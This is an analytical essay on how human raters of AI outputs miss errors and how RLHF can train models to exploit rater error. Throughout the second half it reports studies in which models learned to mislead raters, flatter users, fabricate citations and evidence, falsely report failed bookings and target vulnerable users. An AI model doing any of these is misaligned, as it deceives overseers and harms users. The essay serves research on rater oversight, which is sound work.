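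*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Novices and professionals did not differ significantly. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. The direction of the shift looks secure, but it is less clear that sensitivity never falls. Chen and Howe (2016) point out in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the mammogram results suggest that sensitivity drops as well.

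People may also stop looking sooner as errors become rarer, which can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines when checking is worth the time, and includes an experiment with an AI reviewer that checked drafts of company accounts. The instructions set the time for each line checked at 3 minutes and the penalty for each missed error at 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. The reviewer did check more when the stated error rate was higher, but not in the pattern the theory predicted. It caught 32% of planted errors after one check, 48% after three and all of them after nine. Human raters might stop checking sooner than this calculation would justify, because they spend the time checking while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the developer.

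Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they hadn't yet looked at. Asking them to pick the item that looked most like a target did eliminate it, but it meant they flagged something in every image. The effect came back when researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target.

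Studies of adding a second reader have had mixed results. Chen and Howe cite an experiment by Wolfe's group in which two people tended to miss the same targets. If raters of AI outputs do the same, a second rater will find fewer of the errors the first one missed than if their mistakes were independent.

Wolfe's group had more success with short bursts in which targets were common. They gave people 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target, and interspersed ten blocks of 40 images, with targets in half the images in each block. People got feedback only during these blocks. They then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes.

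### Seeing more problems as problems become rarer

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite tendency in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and the students said whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots didn't change their judgments.

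Telling people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent this, nor did instructing or paying them to be consistent. The same happened with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the neutral faces as threatening. When people playing the role of an ethics board saw fewer unethical research proposals, they began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have approved earlier.

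Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback largely explains the contradiction. They showed people 600 coloured dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In each set, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. The 51 people in the analysis became more reluctant to call a dot blue when they received feedback and more willing when they didn't. Sensitivity hardly changed either way.

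Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, the concept widened only for people who did the set without feedback first. Those who had just finished the set with feedback kept their stricter standard.

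The two effects lead to opposite predictions about how people rate AI outputs. The table shows three raters judging the same late batch of 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong. All three have the same sensitivity as before (d′ = 2.12), but they need different amounts of evidence to call an answer wrong.

| Evidence the rater requires | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
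| Same as before | 24 of 30 | 97 of 970 | 90% |
| More (low-prevalence effect) | 18 of 30 | 30 of 970 | 96% |
| Less (concept change) | 27 of 30 | 194 of 970 | 80% |

The rater who misses the most errors has the highest accuracy. Rejection rates are just as misleading. The third rater rejects 22% of answers, down from 31% in the early batch. A developer who relied on rejections would think the policy had improved only modestly, even though it now makes a tenth as many errors.

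Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the rater is judging. Raters will often work without immediate feedback, because nobody can give it on a new output until someone has established the right verdict. This lack of feedback favours concept change when the possible fault is in plain view, as with a rude tone or a borderline request. A rater has to search for a false date in a long answer, much as a baggage screener searches for a weapon, so the low-prevalence effect is the better guide there. It may still be weaker than in many laboratory studies, since Caruso and colleagues found a smaller shift without feedback on each trial, and no shift in some of the experiments they review. The same rater could therefore reject one answer for a harmless phrase and accept the next despite a false date.

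In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who label data for AI systems missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed an average of 51.1% of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Pooling more people's judgments reduced errors in most conditions but not in that one, because a majority vote is wrong when most people are wrong.

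This supports the low-prevalence effect, but labelling data is different from judging a policy's answers. A developer could test at little cost whether the effect also occurs there. They could put the same 30 wrong and 30 right answers into two batches, one with 30% wrong answers overall and the other with 3%, and assign raters to the batches at random. If the two groups of raters gave different verdicts on the 60 shared answers, rarity would be the likely cause.

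### When the remaining errors are smaller

Training on raters' judgments discourages the errors that raters catch, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that raters miss, even if training doesn't make those errors more convincing.

Suppose the early batch contains 200 gross errors, of which raters catch 95%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch half. They catch 240 of the 300, or 80%. If training leaves 5 gross errors and 25 subtle ones, the same raters will catch about 17 of the 30, or 58%. Their false approval rate has roughly doubled, from 20% to 42%, although they catch each kind of error as often as before. Identifying the cause would require a record of how serious each error was.

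These figures are invented, and the experiments on rarity varied how often targets appeared, not their size. Errors can become rarer and smaller at the same time, so a higher false approval rate late in training does not by itself show that rarity has made raters less attentive.

Raters might notice subtle errors more easily once the gross ones are gone. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests this idea with AI reviewers instead of people. The researchers planted four errors in each copy of a scientific paper and graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. The reviewers detected an error 47% of the time when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gave no sign that blatant errors distracted the reviewers from others. But because every copy contained four errors,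 it can't show whether a subtle error is easier to find alone.

Smaller errors also make it harder to decide whether an answer is wrong. Two raters may both notice that an answer rounds 4.46 to 4.4 but disagree about whether that makes the answer wrong. If raters can only accept or reject, this disagreement looks the same as one where a rater missed the mistake. Asking raters separately what they found and how much it matters would distinguish a lapse of attention from a difference in standards.

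### Seeding known errors

A developer can mix answers with known errors into the raters' ordinary work to estimate the false approval rate directly, without gold labels for thousands of outputs. This may also keep raters alert. Airport screening already works this way in many countries. Becker and colleagues describe software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener immediately after a detection that the threat was fake.

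Becker and colleagues tested whether seeding helps people detect real targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with a known target, followed by feedback, helped them find more of the real targets. In another experiment, with 32 students and two kinds of target, the share they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not increase significantly in either experiment.

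The benefit depended on what the researchers seeded. People looking for both Ts and Os got no better at finding one letter when the seeded displays contained only the other. Eye tracking suggested that seeding drew people's attention towards shapes like the seeded target, without making them search more of the display. If this carries over to text, seeding answers with wrong dates would help raters find wrong dates but not faulty reasoning. A developer would need seeds that resemble the current policy's errors, which are hardest to make for errors nobody has noticed.

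Chen and Howe's result was less encouraging. They compared two ways of reading simulated scans that required the same amount of work. In one, two people read every scan and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read every scan, mixed with seeded scans that raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%, and reviewers checked the scans that person flagged. Seeding made people report more targets but didn't convincingly improve sensitivity. With the more realistic images, both correct detections and false alarms rose. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. However, they compared seeding with adding a second reader, so their result doesn't show that seeding is worse than having one person read without it.

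Any increase in the false alarm rate does more harm when most answers are right, because it applies to more answers. In the late batch, raising the share of errors caught from 80% to 90% would catch 3 more wrong answers. If the false alarm rate rose from 10% to 12% at the same time, raters would reject 19 more right ones. Developers should therefore also seed answers known to be right, so that they can measure both rates. They should keep all the seeds out of the policy's training data. Saved answers from earlier rounds could supply some of the seeds, but their errors may be cruder than those the policy makes now.

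### Marking the faulty passage

Raters can mark the words or sentences they think are wrong instead of judging the whole answer. This reveals disagreements that a single verdict hides. If one rater rejects an answer for a date and another rejects it for a name, their verdicts agree, but at least one of them has missed an error or raised a false alarm. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a similar example from cancer screening. On a slide of many cells, a specialist can correctly mark one abnormal cell, overlook another and mark a normal cell as abnormal.

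When errors are rare, most of a rater's marks can be false alarms even if the rater marks passages instead of judging whole answers. Suppose each of the 1,000 late answers has 20 sentences and each of the 30 wrong answers has one false sentence. Only 0.15% of sentences are then false. A rater who catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the true ones will mark 24 false sentences and about 200 true ones, so only 11% of the marks are justified. The rater of whole answers was right in 20% of rejections. To match that, the rater of sentences could wrongly mark only about 0.5% of the true ones.

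Marking helps mainly because a marked sentence is much quicker to check than a whole answer. A second rater can look up one date in a minute or so, which makes it practical to review every mark and discard the false alarms. The second rater won't find errors that the first left unmarked, so the developer would still need seeded errors to estimate how many there are.

James describes a common method for scoring agreement on marked passages, which treats one rater's marks as correct and calculates how well the other's match them. The score, called F1, combines the share of the second rater's marks that match with the share of the first rater's marks that the second one found. It ignores passages that neither rater marked, so a large amount of correct text can't inflate it. It still falls as errors become rarer, because a larger share of the marks are then false alarms that the raters don't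 share. Applied to the rejections of whole answers in the two batches above, F1 falls from 64% to 24% with no change in the raters. Exact matching also counts "in 1987" and "1987" as a disagreement, so the developer should decide in advance how much overlap counts as a match.

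## Answers that persuade without being right

Training rewards whatever raters approve of, including answers that merely look good. For example, if raters trust a confident tone, a policy can win more approval by sounding confident, whether or not its answers improve. Raters would then accept more of its wrong answers late in training, even if the raters were as careful as before and the errors were no smaller.

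There is little doubt that training on human feedback can produce answers that persuade without being right. Experiments with simulated raters produce this effect easily, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update that flattered users after training on their feedback. The size of the effect in ordinary RLHF with paid raters is much less clear, because the best-known experiment on this had serious problems in its training setup.

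### Why selection rewards rater error

Suppose that a rater's approval of an answer is the answer's true quality plus the rater's error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves. The answers that win the most approval will tend to be both better than average and more overrated than average. On average, the share of their advantage that comes from error is

share = var(error) / (var(quality) + var(error))

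where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The table shows what happens when a rater picks the best of 16 answers and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Standard deviation of quality | Chosen answer's advantage in quality | Chosen answer's advantage from error | Share from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 80% |

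The rater's errors are equally large in every row. But as the answers get closer in quality, which one wins depends less on how good it is and more on how much the rater overrated it. So although a single near-tie does little harm, many of them together can push a policy in a bad direction.

Reinforcement learning follows the same formula under these assumptions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the usual form of training, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training pushes towards higher reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the reward is quality plus error, training raises average quality by β × var(quality) and average error by β × var(error).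 As the answers converge in quality, training improves quality less but raises error by as much as before.

How much a bad habit grows also depends on how common it was at the start. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers cite an invented source, and these answers earn one more point of reward than the rest. At β = 1 their share rises to 23%, and at β = 3 to 69%. If their starting share were only 0.1%, it would rise to 2% at β = 3.

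The "error" in the formula includes only errors that most raters share, such as a liking for confident answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a dataset of chatbot ratings in which identical content received scores across the whole scale. The formula leaves out random disagreement of that kind because it mostly cancels out in training.

Error's share of the advantage may not rise if training makes answers more alike in tone as well as in quality. It can also rise faster than in the table if better answers look worse to raters, perhaps because they express more doubt. With a correlation of −0.5 between quality and error, error contributes none of the advantage when quality has a standard deviation of 1 and half of it when the standard deviation is 0.5. At 0.25, error contributes all of it, so the answers raters choose are no better than average.

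Collecting fresh judgments helps correct only the reward model's mistakes that raters don't share. If a policy exploits a mistake that only the reward model makes, raters will reject the resulting answers in the next round and the reward model will improve, but if raters make the same mistake, they will approve those answers again.

### What raters overrate

Some features of an answer may win approval without making it better. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from two AI models. It warns that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident, more conversational or richer in emojis, even when the information is about as good. Faster answers may also seem more reliable. These are warnings, not measurements, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people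 approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. It also cites a policy whose answers became longer and worse after it was trained with a reward model based on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

Raters can be right to prefer a longer answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging legal work, notes that a good legal answer may be longer because it covers edge cases. To separate length from quality, its researchers regenerated the lower-quality answer in a pair to reverse which answer was longer, then had legal annotators judge the pair again. They collected 300 such comparisons. Raters should switch their choice if they judge by length, but not if they judge by quality.

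The most closely studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater might prefer such an answer because agreement seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's false belief.

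Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models pick up this preference by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts, increasingly so as the number of answers grew, and less sycophantic on the rest.

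Reward models therefore favoured correction more often than agreement. Whether training makes a policy more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts. In the one comparison that Shapira and colleagues report, the policy was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. These results are also stronger evidence about reward models than about raters, since a reward model can fail to recognise a correct answer that its raters would have preferred.

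### The same raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF would unintentionally train models to mislead, whereas other researchers have trained models to do so on purpose. They had human raters check outputs from policies before and after RLHF, then compared the raters' verdicts with gold labels.

One task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team recruited 35 raters through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit.

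The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. Ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The study counted a program as correct only if it passed every official test.

Wen and colleagues trained policies with three different rewards. For QuALITY, they used either a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, or a general one, fitted to votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation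 between different people's verdicts.

| Training setup | Rise in approval | False approval rate, before → after | Rater accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 57.1% → 41.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 68.7% → 54.3% |

The policies' correctness hardly improved in any of the three setups. The false approval rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. In the first setup, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

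On QuALITY, the raters weren't doing much better than that to begin with. The average passage is about 3,700 words, more than most people can read in three minutes, so raters would have had to rely heavily on the policy's argument. A longer time limit might have made them harder to mislead, but the team tried only one limit per task.

The design rules out a change in the raters as the cause of the extra errors. The same group judged outputs from before and after training, on the same questions, without knowing which were which, which is half of the crossed design described earlier. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual raters in the three setups. They did not try less hard, either. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

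The raters' written comments help explain what had changed. On QuALITY, the policy's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical before training, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it still invented quotations and statistics, but they fitted the argument. On APPS, the trained policy wrote more tangled programs, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

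Persuasion is only part of the explanation. The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and that alone raises the false approval rate.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the gold labels and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the flaws in the rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

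The experiment is limited evidence about a policy that improves over many rounds. It compares only two points in time, so the effect might have grown steadily or levelled off early. It also used fixed rewards. With online feedback, raters who noticed invented quotations could have penalised them in the next round, but the policy would also have trained on the mistakes of the raters it was misleading. The experiment can't show which would have had the larger effect.

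### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a more basic problem. On QuALITY, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the argument was true.

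The policy saw only the opening of each passage, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the opening was enough to settle the question, and it judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and it would have received no more reward for doing so. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

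They then reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions, telling it to distrust quotations that didn't appear in the passage. Correctness rose to about 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their write-up gives the starting figure as 36% in one place and 49% in another.

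Another run used the new model and instructions but left out the passage again. Correctness stayed close to chance, whereas with the original code it had fallen as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounted for most of the difference in what the policy learned, while the new model or the new instructions were enough to stop the decline.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. For APPS, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

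Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the passage by design, to simulate a rater who has no time to check a long text. Earlier experiments, they said, had also used judges with less information than the model they were judging. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that developers with less computing power than the leading companies may have to accept this. They had neither told the policy to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. The original paper doesn't discuss these choices, although an appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the passage isn't among them.

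The reply reasonably defends a narrower claim. If the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones and the policy usually can't either, training produces wrong answers that convince even people who have the passage. Raters could be in a similar position on tasks too long or difficult for them to check. But developers normally try to give both models the information they need, and the QuALITY results don't show what happens when they do. So the 24-point rise in false approval is a poor estimate for ordinary RLHF.

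The APPS result is more reliable because the policy received most of the problems in full and its reward at least partly tracked correctness. But the result comes from ten students and one small coding model, and the increase in the students' error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The corrected rerun also doesn't show whether raters would find the better policy's mistakes harder to catch. In one version of the rerun's figures, correctness rose from 49% to 72%. If false approval still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, wrong answers that raters accepted would fall from 24% of all answers to 20%. The policy would be more useful than before, but raters would be more likely to accept a given wrong answer. Testing this would take a human study of the corrected policy, and nobody appears to have published one.

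### Experiments since then

The closest study to a replication with people tested shopping advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help customers choose between products whose features only the chatbot could see. An AI model simulated the customers and supplied their preferences between pairs of conversations. As training went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied, but their purchases served them worse. The researchers scored each outcome −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on price, if the product was suitable.

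They then had 200 people use chatbots trained in two ways. People who used the one trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation, but only 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs. Their purchases scored −0.16 on average, which is worse than buying nothing. The study shows that people can be satisfied with advice that harms them. It doesn't show how much of this came from training, because nobody used the chatbot as it was before training.

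*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap by comparing one of these models before and after training, using an AI judge to classify its claims. When the chatbot had no information about a feature, it claimed in 20.9% of cases before training that the product had it, and in 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The simulated customers couldn't check these claims, just as the reward model in the QuALITY experiment couldn't check an argument against the passage.

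Invented citations are another test, because a false reference looks the same as a real one until someone looks it up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports an experiment on 900 legal, scientific and medical questions. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for models before post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant) and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations increased fabrication much more in the post-trained models than in the raw ones. Naboulsi also fitted a simple preference model to surface features such as the number of citations, with no data on which were real. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations.

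We would expect this if raters reward citations without checking them. But post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that always supplies the citations it is asked for will invent some. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it didn't. The verdict on whether rewards caused the fabrication was "possibly, but not proven". Establishing the cause would require training the same model with different rewards.

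In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. They rewarded the models mainly for raising an AI juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence not on the list was invented. Within 100 training steps against a juror that was hard to convince, the prosecutor went from about one invented claim per case to more than six.

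The prosecutor model invented more claims as training went on, but the later inventions were easier for one fixed version of the model to recognise. Later versions of the model were worse at recognising the same inventions. Training had made the prosecutor more persuasive to its juror, but a careful reader with the list of evidence might have caught more of its falsehoods than before. The false approval rate of human raters could therefore rise or fall, depending on whether they check claims or react to the overall impression.

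### When users do the rating

The shopping experiments imitate users rather than paid raters. A paid rater usually has written instructions and some training, and a developer can score the rater's work against gold labels. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button has no such guidance or checks, and may be reacting to how pleasant the answer was. But users know what they wanted, and they sometimes find out whether the advice worked. Developers may also be tempted to train on user feedback because it is free and abundant.

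Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the belief the answer flatters. They didn't test this. If they are right, the risk applies to paid raters as well as users, since the paid raters for Llama 2 also wrote their own prompts. A developer could test the conjecture by having both the person who wrote the prompt and someone else judge each pair of answers.

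A policy can also learn to treat users differently from one another. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), an AI model simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one scenario, a booking system failed without the user seeing the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy scenario, only some users rewarded the policy for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these were just 2% of users, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

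Such a change would barely show up in an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect it. But the researchers described the vulnerable users in a way meant to make them recognisable as gullible or dependent, and real users may be harder to tell apart.

A GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April shows the problem in a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*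 (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's offline tests before the release missed the problem, although some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". The testers were told to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. Users in live comparisons liked the new version, and the company launched it.

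OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. It does show that users can prefer a model in a test and object to it days later, possibly because a single flattering answer is pleasant and the pattern becomes obvious only over many conversations. A rater who sees one pair of answers at a time would miss the pattern too. Users might never have noticed a less conspicuous fault, such as an invented quotation.

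### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to give the reward model the material it needs to check an answer, as Chandna and colleagues did. Human raters need the same material and enough time to use it.

Developers can also wait until the consequences of an answer are known before asking for a rating. Liang and colleagues did this in simulation. After a customer chose a product, an AI model checked whether it had the required feature, and the customer rated the chatbot only after seeing the result. The chatbot gains less from exaggerating because it can't change what this check reveals. People who used the chatbot trained this way rated it 3.69 at first and 3.71 after learning the outcome. Their purchases scored 0.43, compared with −0.16 with the other chatbot, and the regret rate was 23%, compared with 64%. The method suits purchases better than, say, career advice, where the consequences take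 years to appear and are hard to simulate.

If a developer already knows what raters overrate, it can subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's answers that agree with the user's false belief, and m₀ is the same average over those that don't. The penalty is one point if every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting one, and zero if correcting answers already earn more. The method requires a way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

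Penalties also helped in the courtroom experiment, where Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining them with a list of acceptable tactics and a few honest examples. Training the model to recognise fabrications did not reliably stop it from making them.

Williams and colleagues used AI judges to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, which reduced harmful behaviour in some scenarios but led to subtler manipulation in others. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests more than it improved the model's behaviour towards users.

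Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers from the policy's internal activity. They adapted a method that had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The adapted method did little better than guessing on the policies that RLHF had made more convincing.

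## Work that takes an expert to judge

Persuasive answers can mislead raters even on subjects they know well. Raters can also fall behind because developers give a policy harder tasks in new subjects as it improves. A rater who could judge a news summary may be unable to check a physics calculation.

Studies of machine translation leave little doubt that experts and non-experts judge the same outputs differently once the outputs are good. There is less evidence from other fields. Experts cost several times as much as non-experts, and on the hardest tasks they disagree with one another and sometimes get the reference answer wrong.

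### How the tasks outgrow the raters

A task that the policy always gets right teaches it little, so developers look for tasks on which it still fails. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, each with a checklist of what a good answer should cover. The experts had to rewrite each question or checklist until an AI model's answer met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. They would have had to write even harder questions for a stronger model.

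A rater may fail to judge such work because they lack the knowledge or the time, or because the field has no settled answer. A developer can address the first two problems by hiring experts and paying for more of their time, but this won't settle questions that are still open in the field.

All three limits appear in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, four to each proposal, and then discussed their disagreements in pairs. From the transcripts, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 6% to confusing text, which more time might have fixed. In 9%, one researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, which running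 the research might settle. A further 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which is a matter of values.

### What happened in machine translation

Researchers have been comparing expert and non-expert judgments the longest in machine translation, where systems went from clumsy to nearly human within a few years. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition in which people rate the systems. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the 730,000 judgments in 2019, and machine translation researchers supplied the rest. Only about half of the crowd judgments came from workers who had passed quality control.

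By then, translators had begun to doubt such ratings. In 2018, one team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the test with professional translators and with bilingual people without translation qualifications. It cites an earlier project in 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

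Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then had professionals re-rate leading systems from the 2020 competition, along with human translations. Professionals and crowd workers scored the same passages on the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

| What they rated | Crowd workers' averages | Professionals' averages |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, two ordinary human translations | 5.31 and 5.20 | 5.16 and 4.90 |
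| English to German, seven machine systems | 4.85 to 5.11 | 3.32 to 3.95 |
| Chinese to English, two human translations | 5.09 and 5.03 | 4.34 and 4.29 |
| Chinese to English, eight machine systems | 4.83 to 5.11 | 3.89 to 4.03 |

The crowd workers scored nearly everything about 5. For Chinese, they gave a machine's translations the highest average score, while the professionals rated both human translations clearly higher than the mach
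 translations. Each average covers at least 1,400 passages, so random noise can't explain much of the difference. The crowd workers seem to have shared a tendency to overlook mistakes in the machine translations.

The competition's official results differed even more from a detailed error count by professionals. The two rankings correlated weakly for German and negatively for Chinese. The methods also differed for Chinese, where the official raters compared each output with a human translation and didn't read the original. But one German entry suggests that the official raters shared a bias. It was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The official raters placed it last of ten, whereas the professionals placed it third, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues conclude that less expert raters favour literal translations, which are easier to check.

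Translation systems have improved a great deal since 2020, but the gap between raters persists. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026) compared three groups of raters on the same passages, translated from English to Russian by one human and seven machine systems. WMT's own raters had judged these translations in 2024. The researchers added in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English, and 13 professional translators.

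| Raters | Median time per translated passage | Errors marked per passage | Share of the professionals' errors they also marked | Statistically distinct groups among the 8 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 21% | 2 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 52% | 6 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | (reference) | 7 |

Seven of the eight systems were statistically indistinguishable in the WMT ratings. The raters had missed most of the differences between the systems, so a developer relying on their ratings might have wrongly concluded that the systems had converged.

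The table can't separate the effects of knowledge and time, because the better-qualified groups also worked more slowly. The in-house evaluators followed nearly the same procedure as the WMT raters, but took more than four times as long and marked five times as many errors. So even without professional training, careful people can find many more errors than hurried ones. The professionals also used a more detailed form, which may have prompted them to mark more errors. Popov and colleagues couldn't afford to have the same people try every method.

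The professionals marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators reported. The rest must be a mixture of false alarms and errors that the professionals missed. Neither this study nor the one by Freitag and colleagues followed fixed groups of raters for years as systems improved, so we don't know how fast the gap between experts and non-experts grows.

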